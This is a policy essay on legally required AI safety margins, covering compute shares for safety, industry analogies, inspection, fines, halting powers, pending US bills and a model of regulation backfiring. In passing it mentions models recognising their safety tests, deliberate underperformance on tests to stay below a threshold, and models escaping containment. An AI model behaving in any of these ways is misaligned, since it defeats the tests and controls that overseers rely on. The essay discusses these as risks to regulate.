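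The United States has no national standard for electricity reserves, and RMI, a clean-energy research group, describes only one regional standard with federal approval. FERC approved it in *Planning Resource Adequacy Assessment Reliability Standard* (2011), which requires the region's planners to assess their reserves against the one-day criterion every year and document the results. Lawmakers could copy this for AI by having developers calculate a margin by a common method for a year or two before requiring them to hold one.

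Electricity planners have mostly prevented power shortages, but their method for setting margins is weakest when many plants fail for the same reason. In February 2021, extreme cold disabled much of Texas's generating capacity at once, and millions of people lost power. AI safeguards could also fail together. A model that can detect one safety test may well detect the rest, so five tests may provide little more protection than one.

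### Margins in aviation, banking and Chinese mining

An airliner on an American domestic flight must carry enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to an alternate airport if one is required, and then fly for 45 more minutes. Regulators chose a round number, but airlines can check it against the records of millions of flights. The worst failures have come from ignoring the reserve, as in 2016, when a LaMia charter flight left Bolivia with barely enough fuel to reach Medellín and ran out just before landing, killing 71 people.

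Aircraft structures have to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. American authorities chose this factor in the 1930s, when it fitted their experience with earlier aircraft and the properties of the aluminium alloys of the time. Manufacturers can test directly whether a structure meets it. In 2006, Airbus bent an A380 wing until it broke, slightly below the required load, and then strengthened the design. Wings now very rarely break in normal flight, though this is partly because of regular inspections.

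Bank regulators had less success with a fixed number. The first Basel accord, in 1988, required international banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their assets, weighted by risk. The figure was a compromise among national regulators. Banks then reduced the capital they needed by buying assets that the rules classed as safe, including highly rated mortgage securities, much as an AI developer might relabel its research. Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of about 11% days before it collapsed in 2008.

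After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators raised banks' capital requirements and added an adjustable buffer, usually of up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. National authorities raise the buffer when lending grows dangerously fast and lower it in a downturn. The Bank of England cut it from 1% to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending through the pandemic. Banks kept lending, but the government guaranteed many of the loans, so nobody knows how much the buffer helped.

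China has the closest equivalent to a safety floor. Since 2004, coal mines there have had to set aside a fixed sum for safety work for every tonne they dig, and the government later extended similar funds to other dangerous industries. Under rules from 2022, the rate runs from 5 yuan a tonne at opencast mines to 50 yuan at the underground mines most prone to sudden bursts of gas. A mine must therefore set aside more if it digs more coal or has more dangerous seams. Deaths in Chinese coal mines fell from about 6,000 in 2004 to a few hundred a year by 2020, but the government also closed thousands of small, dangerous mines in those years, so it is unclear from these figures how much the funds contributed.

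All these industries know roughly what load they have to withstand, and they have long records of failure. An engineer can measure the gusts that hit a wing, and building a stronger wing doesn't change them, but criminals respond to a new filter on an AI model by looking for ways around it. AI's record is also far too short. By the rule used earlier for test runs, showing with 95% confidence that a developer's yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1% would take about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for five developers.

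Lawmakers regulating AI can therefore borrow methods from these industries, but the percentages have little bearing on AI. China's method of setting different rates for different hazards would suit a rule that covers both a chatbot maker and a company training agents to break into computers. The aircraft industry's practice of testing to destruction would suit containment, where a developer can have its strongest model try to escape and see how much effort it takes.

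### A worked case: 25% at 205 points

The third approach is to start with a modest requirement and raise it as models improve. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposes that developers commit 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and more after that, with government pressure if necessary. The ECI is a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests.

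The 25% comes from nuclear power. ptd cites sources in which safety takes 20–30% of a plant's capital costs at the low end, and picks the midpoint. The 205 comes from a comparison of damage:

1. The worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, cost $700 billion. ptd puts the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion.
2. The strongest public model at the time of the theft, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169.
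3. Five more points used to mean that models could do tasks twice as long. ptd assumes that they also double the danger.
4. Going from $4.5 billion to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings, or 36 points, and 169 plus 36 is 205.

Replacing the $4.5 billion with $3 billion or $6 billion moves the threshold only to 208 or 203. The third step matters much more, because the threshold would be 242 if the danger doubled every ten points instead of every five. ptd admits that the five-point assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate.

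A more basic problem is that neither set of figures shows that a danger the size of Chernobyl calls for a 25% margin. The nuclear figures show what builders spend on safety, and the damage figures show when an AI attack might be as costly as Chernobyl. The Chernobyl reactor also lacked the full containment building that is standard in Western plants, so the damage came from a plant with less protection than the 25% is supposed to represent.

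The 25% that nuclear builders spend on safety may not be the right share even for nuclear power. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, blames much of the cost of American reactors on federal rules that treat them more harshly than gas plants. The two newest reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost about $35 billion, nearly 20 times as much per unit of capacity as a new gas plant. Part of that cost came from financing a long construction period, and Pielke is only one commentator. But if he is even partly right, the 25% reflects what regulators demanded as much as what safety was worth.

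Capital costs are also a poor match for compute. A containment building protects one plant, so its nearest equivalent in AI is the monitoring and security around a model, whereas the 25% would go to safety in general, including research that might produce nothing for years.

The threshold may also come too late. If each doubling takes four months, models will reach 205 in early 2029. ptd notes that a forecast by the AI Futures Project predicts that AI will outperform top experts at 210. Safety research would get its 25% about four months before that milestone, too little time for most research projects. ptd accepts that the demand is small next to other plans. An example in Dean and Larsen (2026), *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, cuts capability research from 66% of compute to 20%. ptd argues that companies might agree to the smaller demand, and that it would set a precedent for stronger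 ones.

Gan offers a way to test whether 25% is feasible, by choosing how much customers can give up and calculating how much compute that frees for safety. In Gan's baseline, capability research has 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. If customers may lose 11.5% of the value they would otherwise get during the 18 months of full-speed progress, safety's share can rise to 14.8%. Using more of the extra compute early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. By the same equations, raising safety's share to 25% by taking compute only from customers would reduce that value by about a quarter. The 11.5% is Gan's own choice, but legislators may find it easier to debate how much service customers should lose than to debate the value of *k*.

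### Should the share rise with capability?

A fixed percentage already means more safety work every year, because developers keep buying more compute. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled in about six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At that pace, a developer that spent a constant 5% on safety would be buying 16 times as much safety compute after two years.

Greater danger alone doesn't justify also raising the percentage spent on safety. In the spending model, each doubling of the harm adds only $1.4 billion to the best amount to spend. If the danger doubled 7.3 times by 205 points, as ptd assumes, that amount would rise from $12.4 billion to $22.5 billion. Over the same 29 months, compute budgets growing at Anthropic's recent pace would increase about 28-fold, so the best share to spend on safety would fall sharply.

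A better argument for a rising share is that safety gets harder as models improve, so each dollar removes less risk. Some evidence supports this, since testers need far more runs to clear a model that recognises most of its tests. But even if *k* fell tenfold by 205 points, the best amount to spend on safety would rise to about $179 billion, 14 times its present level, and budgets would still have grown faster. AI agents could also make safety research cheaper. Supporters of a rising share therefore have to show that safety is getting harder very quickly, or that the starting share was too low.

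The second of these is plausible, because a law that starts at 5% would do so out of caution, without evidence that 5% is enough, and the increases would correct that deliberately low start. They should be gradual. If the margin jumped to 25% at 205 points, a developer would have a strong reason to hold its score at 204 or train its model to do badly on the tests. If the margin rose evenly from 5% at 169 points to 25% at 205, each point on the index would add little more than half a percentage point, so a developer would gain almost nothing by hiding a point. The rule would have to use the score of the developer's best model, released or not.

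A simple rule may be good enough. Gan finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works is only slightly worse than choosing the share afterwards. However, if safety work also speeds up capability research, regulators need to learn how large that effect is before they fix a high share.

### Setting it too low or too high

In the spending model, setting the margin too low costs society more than setting it too high. The best total spending, $12.4 billion, leaves an expected loss of $2 billion. A law that produced half that spending would save $6.2 billion but raise the expected loss to $45 billion, leaving society about $36 billion worse off. A law that produced 50% more than the best total would waste about $4 billion. On these numbers, a lawmaker who is unsure of the right margin should choose a larger one.

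That advice fails where researchers have no good ideas, because the engineers might have built something useful instead. And if the requirement slows development, the harm from delaying better medicines or cheaper services could easily exceed the wasted research money. So requiring too large a reserve is a much smaller mistake than requiring too long a wait, if the company gets the reserve back.

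Starting with a low margin is also risky, because initial numbers tend to persist. Engineers still use the 1.5 safety factor from the 1930s, and utilities still plan for one day in ten years despite decades of criticism. If Congress passed a 5% floor as an experiment, the floor could still be 5% in 2040.

Bank regulators normally give up to a year's notice before raising the adjustable buffer, so that banks have time to find the capital. If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold in a year. An AI law would do better to set out the whole schedule of increases in the margin at the start, so that developers can hire researchers and plan experiments ahead.

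The regulator could then pause an increase if safety teams were leaving their chips idle or running experiments that outside reviewers found pointless. It could bring one forward if developers were turning down promising safety projects for lack of compute, or if escapes were becoming more frequent. The increases should take effect unless the regulator publishes a reason to stop them, because a developer that wanted to keep the floor low would then have to produce evidence. If each increase needed the regulator's approval, the developer would only have to delay the decision.

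## Checking compliance and enforcing the rule

### What the developer must record

A developer knows whether it kept 5% of its compute on safety research or held a model back for a month. A regulator has to find out, mostly from the developer's own records. Each kind of safety margin needs different ones:

| Requirement | What the developer records | How an inspector checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of compute | Every job on every chip, with its purpose | Compares the total with electricity and cloud bills, and reads a random sample of jobs |
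| Testing period | The date of each model version and who used it | Confirms that customers got the version that testers had |
| Distance below a danger level | All test scores, including those of abandoned tests | Repeats some tests and looks for missing runs |
| Financial reserve | Where the money is and who can withdraw it | Asks the bank |

The records of chip use would be enormous, but an inspector would need to read very few of them. If 5% of the jobs labelled as safety research are something else, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An inspector who recognises only half of the mislabelled jobs would need to sample about 120 for the same chance of catching one. Sampling can't find work that the developer left out of the records, so comparing the records with the electricity bill is just as important.

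Congress has so far considered requiring more general records. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would make large developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk levels they watch for, how they test for them, and how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Developers would also have to report serious incidents and undergo an annual audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An outsider could learn from these documents what a developer had promised, but not how many chips its safety team used in a given month.

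A law also needs to make someone responsible for false records. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed that executives sign quarterly safety certifications under penalty of perjury, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Executives have more reason to check the records if they might go to prison than if their company might pay a fine.

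### Who inspects

Government staff are the obvious choice to check compliance, since they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that with only about five frontier developers, government could assess models faster and more independently than a private industry that doesn't exist yet. But the paper also criticises a proposed framework that would let a developer release its model if government testers missed a deadline. Under such a rule, an understaffed agency could do little more than delay the release.

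The Commerce Department's testing center could not do this work in mid-2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in government or at the companies was legally required to listen to it, and that the White House removed its newly chosen head after four days. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on their latest models listed several vulnerabilities found by the center's British counterpart but none found by the American center.

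Paying for enough evaluators would be much easier than finding them. Twenty evaluators at each of five developers, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $50 million a year. That is several times the center's budget, which Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts at $15 million and the Associated Press at $10 million. But if the developers split the cost equally through a levy, each would pay $10 million, or about 0.02% of revenue for a company with revenue of $60 billion. The center would also need to find a hundred qualified people who don't already work for a developer. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that the companies employ most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector.

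Supporters of licensed private auditors think this shortage is a reason to create a market. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that government can't simply pay its own staff to run the tests because the tests don't exist yet. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, expects competing firms to keep improving their methods, whereas a test written into law would go out of date. The FRONTIER Act would create such a market by requiring developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier could see their unredacted records at any time and would have to report any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

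However, verifiers may be lenient in order to be rehired, as may the evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill. With five possible clients, a verifier that loses one loses a fifth of its market. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry, and it would bar developers from hiring an annual auditor in which they have a financial interest. These rules address ownership but not the hope of repeat business. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that an earlier draft of the act also shielded verifiers from liability. That may attract firms to a risky business, but it removes one of their reasons to be careful.

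An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, and can be a government official or work for a private organisation. The advantage over a yearly audit is that the evaluator can follow discussions about whether to delay a launch as they happen. AI improves so quickly that a yearly auditor may be studying decisions about a model that is long out of date.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Senator Adam Schiff welcomed the idea and, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), called for a law that would require it of every company. Less than three months later, it is too early to judge whether the two companies have fully kept their promises. Outsiders would need to know how many evaluators each company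 has admitted, whether they can read internal messages and training records, whether they can publish findings without the company's approval, and whether the company can send them away. METR and Redwood's pilot review at OpenAI found a flaw in the company's monitoring, so outside access can work without a law. But evaluators who can lose that access have a reason to be diplomatic about what they find.

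Even with legal protection, someone who works beside the same engineers for two years may start to see problems as they do. Moving evaluators between companies would limit this capture, but it would make trade secrets harder to protect. An evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic would still know how OpenAI trains its models, and that knowledge could be worth billions of dollars. The companies' objection is fair, though they already run the same risk with their own researchers, since California doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a rival. Evaluators could spend a year back at their agency between postings, so that much of what they know would be out of date before they joined another company. They could also be limited to reading sensitive files on the developer's premises.

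The remaining model is an industry body under public supervision. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report from that month that the White House was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, whose fees fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI version could hire much faster than a federal agency and pay salaries closer to the industry's.

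FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so no single broker has much influence over it. An AI body with five main members would depend on each for a large part of its budget, and on the five together for nearly all of its expertise. Its power to punish them might also be limited. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA and its predecessor also inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud. The SEC missed it too, despite detailed tips, so using government inspectors doesn't guarantee a good inspection.

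### How to pay an inspector

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually direct evidence on who should pay auditors. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the state regulator to change this at randomly chosen factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

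The method should carry over well to test scores and chip records, which a second inspector can check. It is less useful for judging whether a company's safety research is good, because two honest experts may disagree.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) finds that when government pays private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, the scheme can fail because companies learn how hard each regulator looks. Companies behave well under a thorough regulator, so it finds nothing and earns no bounty. A careless regulator also earns nothing, because it misses the risks its companies take, but it has spent less. The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", under which government pays the regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed something it should have found.

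A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $20 million more than a superficial one, the reward is $50 million in either scheme, and government discovers half of the missed breaches:

| Payment scheme | Thorough inspector | Superficial inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each breach found | Loses $20 million | Earns nothing |
| Fee, unless government discovers a missed breach | Earns $30 million | Earns $25 million on average |

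Under the second scheme, private inspectors are better off being thorough only if the government discovers more than 40% of the breaches they miss. The government therefore needs its own staff to repeat some inspections, and it needs developers' employees to be willing to report problems. Private inspectors reduce the government's work but can't replace its expertise. The scheme is also weakest against the worst dangers, because the government might discover a missed breach only when it causes a catastrophe.

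The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules work similarly. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives a firm whose whole business is verification a strong reason to check carefully. But regulators may hesitate to revoke a licence if there are only two or three verifiers. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, only four large firms remained to audit the world's biggest companies, and governments have been wary of losing another.

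### When a fine deters

Inspection leads to compliance only if a company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rule. If the company gains *G* from a breach, inspectors detect the breach with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*, the expected fine is *pF*, so it deters the company only if *F* is greater than *G*/*p*.

The EU can fine frontier developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, the largest fine available against them. For a company with revenue of $60 billion, the maximum is $1.8 billion. If a violation has an even chance of going undetected, the expected fine is at most $0.9 billion, or about five and a half days of revenue.

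The value of a month's lead depends on how fast the company is growing. Suppose its revenue is running at $60 billion a year and doubling annually. If it reached every stage of that growth one month earlier, it would take in about $5.1 billion more over the following year. Serving customers costs Anthropic about a seventh of its revenue, and subtracting the same share here leaves $4.4 billion. If the chance of detection is 50%, the fine would have to exceed $8.8 billion, or about 15% of current annualized revenue, to make breaking the rule unprofitable on average.

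That is probably near the top of the range, because a company that skips a month of tests speeds up one model and not its whole business. If only a fifth of its growth depended on that model, the month would be worth just under $0.9 billion, and the EU's maximum would barely deter it. American penalties are nowhere near even the lower figure:

| Penalty | Maximum for one breach lasting 30 days | Expected cost at even odds of detection |
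|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | $1–3 million | $0.5–1.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July version), ordinary breach | $30 million | $15 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, ordinary breach | $60 million | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $300 million | $150 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order | $600 million | $300 million |
| EU AI Act, on revenue of $60 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |

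The state figures come from IAPP, and those for the AI Kill Switch Act from Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A 50% chance of being caught is too low an estimate for a company that defies an emergency order, since officials would be watching it closely. The federal bills also set fines per violation or per day, so a prosecutor who proved several simultaneous violations could seek a larger total. But reaching $8.8 billion at $1 million a day would take nearly 300 simultaneous violations.

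Better inspection lowers the fine needed to deter a breach. If inspectors caught nine breaches in ten, a fine of $4.9 billion would deter the company in the example. Lawmakers who can't agree on very large fines therefore have a good reason to spend more on inspectors. They could also set fines as a share of revenue, as the EU does, because a fixed sum soon becomes trivial to a company whose revenue doubles every year.

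### The power to halt a model

A regulator who can stop a company from releasing or using a model can set a penalty without knowing what a month is worth to the company. Suppose a company skips a month of testing and inspectors catch such breaches half the time. A one-month delay would cancel the company's gain only when it is caught, so it would still come out ahead on average. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the delay has to be longer than 1/*p* months, which is two months in this case. This assumes that every month is worth about the same, and the delay makes customers wait for a model that may turn out to be safe. But the penalty remains effective however fast the company grows.

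A more urgent reason for a power to halt is that a fine imposed the following year would not stop a model that is helping people build weapons now, or one that its developer can't contain.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers only this emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As in Anthropic's draft bill, a catastrophic risk means one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

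Such a power couldn't easily enforce a safety margin. If a rule requires stronger safeguards ten points below the danger level, a model that breaks it by five points is by definition not yet dangerous, so there is no emergency. The regulator could only fine the developer, and the fine is too small. Fathom supports the bill but wants government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. A law with a margin needs a halting power that applies whenever a developer breaches the margin, even if no one can show immediate danger.

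Wording can also leave gaps in emergency powers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

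The most serious objection to a power to block models is that politicians will abuse it. A president could hold up the models of a company that had criticised him, or threaten to do so unless it dropped a lawsuit. The company might give in before any order was issued, because even a wrongful order could ruin it. On the figures above, a 45-day delay to the company's growth would cost it nearly $8 billion in revenue over the next year.

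Recent events make this fear reasonable. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its most advanced models. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, and the testing center's evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the decision's legal basis. The department lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider. Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for permission to release it more widely. The Center for American Progress treats this as de facto government approval of models.

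These cases also weaken the objection, because officials blocked models without any new law, and a statute could restrain that power. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court. Federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only under the Act, though they might still claim other grounds.

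Under the June draft of the same legislation, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release, according to the Washington Examiner. This process is slower but safer, because a judge is harder for a president to pressure than a Secretary of Commerce is. A sensible compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for a week or two and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Testers should also send their findings directly to the court, so that officials can't suppress a result they dislike.

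### What the law requires now

No measure in force or before Congress sets a minimum size for a safety margin, although Becker's proposed bill would fix a share of research. Most measures require disclosure, and some leave a regulator free to set a margin later:

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Main duty | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | None |
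| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | In a voluntary code, with no minimum size |
| FRONTIER Act | In Congress, in a revised version | Framework, audits and a licensed verifier | None |
| MONITOR Act | In Congress | Approval before release | Depends on the test for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Meet federal safety standards | The regulator could set one |
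| Anthropic's draft bill | Not introduced | Testing by the developer and registered evaluators | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal and external auditors | None |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state laws that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which adds outside audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reports that the auditors check whether a company follows its own safety policies. A company that promises eight weeks of testing and delivers six would therefore fail, while one that promises and delivers a single week would pass, even though the first tested for longer. Such audits make companies more likely to keep their promises, but also give them a reason to promise less.

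California's AB 1405 covers auditors' registration and conflicts of interest, and SB 813 covers independent organisations that assess AI systems. Neither sets the level of safety a model must meet.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Together with large fines, these powers are the strongest now in force in the West. Their weak point is the standard they enforce. The law sets no numerical safety margin, so the Commission has to persuade a court that a particular developer's margin was too small. The Commission also can't stop an American company from using a model internally in the United States.

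Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the revised FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the Act. It would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors. The July version would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three leading bills because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

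In the July version, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, with no safety margin. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $49 billion would pass, although a small error in either estimate could reverse the result, and the actual uncertainty would be far larger. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises how little the July bill does to set up the office that would run the scheme.

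Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, under which a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough, whereas under the FRONTIER Act officials have to show that a model is dangerous in order to stop it. Licensing makes it easier to require a safety margin, because the agency can refuse approval when the evidence is uncertain. But it also leaves more room for political abuse, because the agency can delay a release without having to issue an order and defend it. Independent verifiers would do the checking, as in the FRONTIER Act.

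Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before either internal or public use. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for harm their models caused others through unintended actions. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, call it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

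Its most unusual provision would let the Commerce Department's center require developers to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". This comes closest to a required margin, and slower growth can partly substitute for a larger margin. In the earlier example, the regulator had to require safeguards from a measured time horizon of 28 hours, partly because the horizon could grow by a factor of 1.68 between tests. If a limit on growth lengthened the doubling time from four months to eight, that factor would fall to 1.30, and the regulator could raise the threshold to 36 hours.

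A limit on inputs is much easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because a company could break a capability limit without meaning to, or appear to meet it by testing badly. But a limit on inputs misses progress that comes from better methods, so a regulator would want both. The provision will be as weak as an audit of a company's own promises if developers specify the bounds and the center can't reject generous ones.

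Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is its timing. The emergency powers would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would not apply for 18 months. At the pace assumed earlier, the length of tasks that models can do would grow about 23-fold while developers prepared to comply. Bringing in the embedded evaluators sooner would help, because they could begin collecting the records that the later standards need.

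Anthropic's draft bill has the same gap as the FRONTIER Act, because it too would allow a model to be blocked only in an emergency. The White House has moved faster than Congress but asks for less. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, but AP notes that the accord behind the deadline is voluntary. A developer could also meet the deadline by hiring an auditor with little access and no right to publish.

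### An agreement that binds the companies

State legislators have asked developers to make a verified agreement. It could take effect long before a federal law and cover internal use, which most state rules hardly address. Developers would also watch each other closely, since each would lose customers if a rival cheated.

Enforcing the agreement would be harder. If it is a contract, a company that keeps it can sue one that doesn't. But American courts generally enforce agreed damages only when the amount is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and strike out sums meant to punish. So a company that expects to be caught only half the time would still gain by cheating whenever its gain was more than half of its rivals' loss. The companies could instead agree that any company caught cheating must pause for longer than the time it gained, with a neutral evaluator deciding when the pause ends. A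 court might be more willing to order a pause than to award a punitive sum.

Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to delay their products look much like a cartel. States can protect such an agreement from federal competition law if state law clearly authorises it and state officials actively supervise it. California could pass such a law without waiting for Congress, but it would need its own inspectors able to tell whether the companies were keeping to the agreement.

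## When a safety requirement makes matters worse

A safety rule can leave people less safe even if every company it covers obeys it. It may lead companies it doesn't cover to do less safety work, or careful companies to cut theirs to the legal minimum. It may also slow American developers while rivals abroad don't slow down.

### How a weak minimum can backfire

For many AI products, one firm (the developer) trains a general-purpose model and another (the specialist) adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

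In the model, the two firms first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then decides how much to invest in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final safety level, because buyers pay for safety, and each firm's cost is the square of its own effort. If the firms share revenue equally, each stops at an effort of 0.25, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.19 after costs, in arbitrary units.

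Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.40. The product is already at 0.50, but the rule causes its final safety to fall to 0.40. The developer now knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.40 even if the developer does no safety work. By doing none, the developer earns half of 0.40, or 0.20, which is more than the 0.19 it earned before. The specialist does all the work and earns only 0.04, but that is better than giving up the product. Without the rule, a developer that did nothing would have earned only 0.125, because the specialist would have stopped at 0.25.

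The formulas give these results for different rules:

| Rule | Developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Product must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Product must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
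| Developer must reach 0.50 and product 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the developer and the specialist share revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 for the specialist makes the product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect, and a higher one keeps the product at least as safe as before. The harmful range is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue. If it takes 80%, minimums from about 0.30 make the product less safe, but if it takes 20%, only those above 0.45 do.

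Firms that can renegotiate after they hear about the rule will avoid some of these cases. If they choose the split that earns them the most together, a minimum of 0.45 still backfires, but a minimum of 0.40 no longer does. At a minimum of 0.40, they give the developer slightly less than 40% of the revenue. A developer with a smaller share was doing less safety work to begin with, so it saves less by stopping.

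In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues also let the firms invest in performance. They prove that some weak safety minimum for the specialist will reduce safety whenever costs rise with the square of effort and both firms would have invested in both safety and performance without it. Minimums for both firms can also reduce safety if the specialist's is much stricter, but a minimum for the developer alone never does. If the market would produce no safety without a rule, a weak rule can't reduce it.

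The last row of the table shows how a rule can help everyone. With a minimum for each firm, safety doubles and both firms earn a third more than without a rule. They couldn't achieve this by agreement, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised. The developer would expect this and cut its own effort first.

The backfiring result is an argument against proposals to regulate only the uses of AI and not the underlying models. It does not count against Becker's floor or the FRONTIER Act, because both apply to developers.

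The model also leaves out a lot. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. Its specialist can buy from only one developer, whereas a real developer that left more work to its customers might lose them to a rival. It also assumes the specialist can do any safety work the developer skips. A medical software company can check its summaries for errors, but it can't easily find a flaw hidden in the AI model it bought. And because the model assumes buyers pay for every bit of safety, it mostly leaves out harm to outsiders.

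### A model in which weak rules don't backfire

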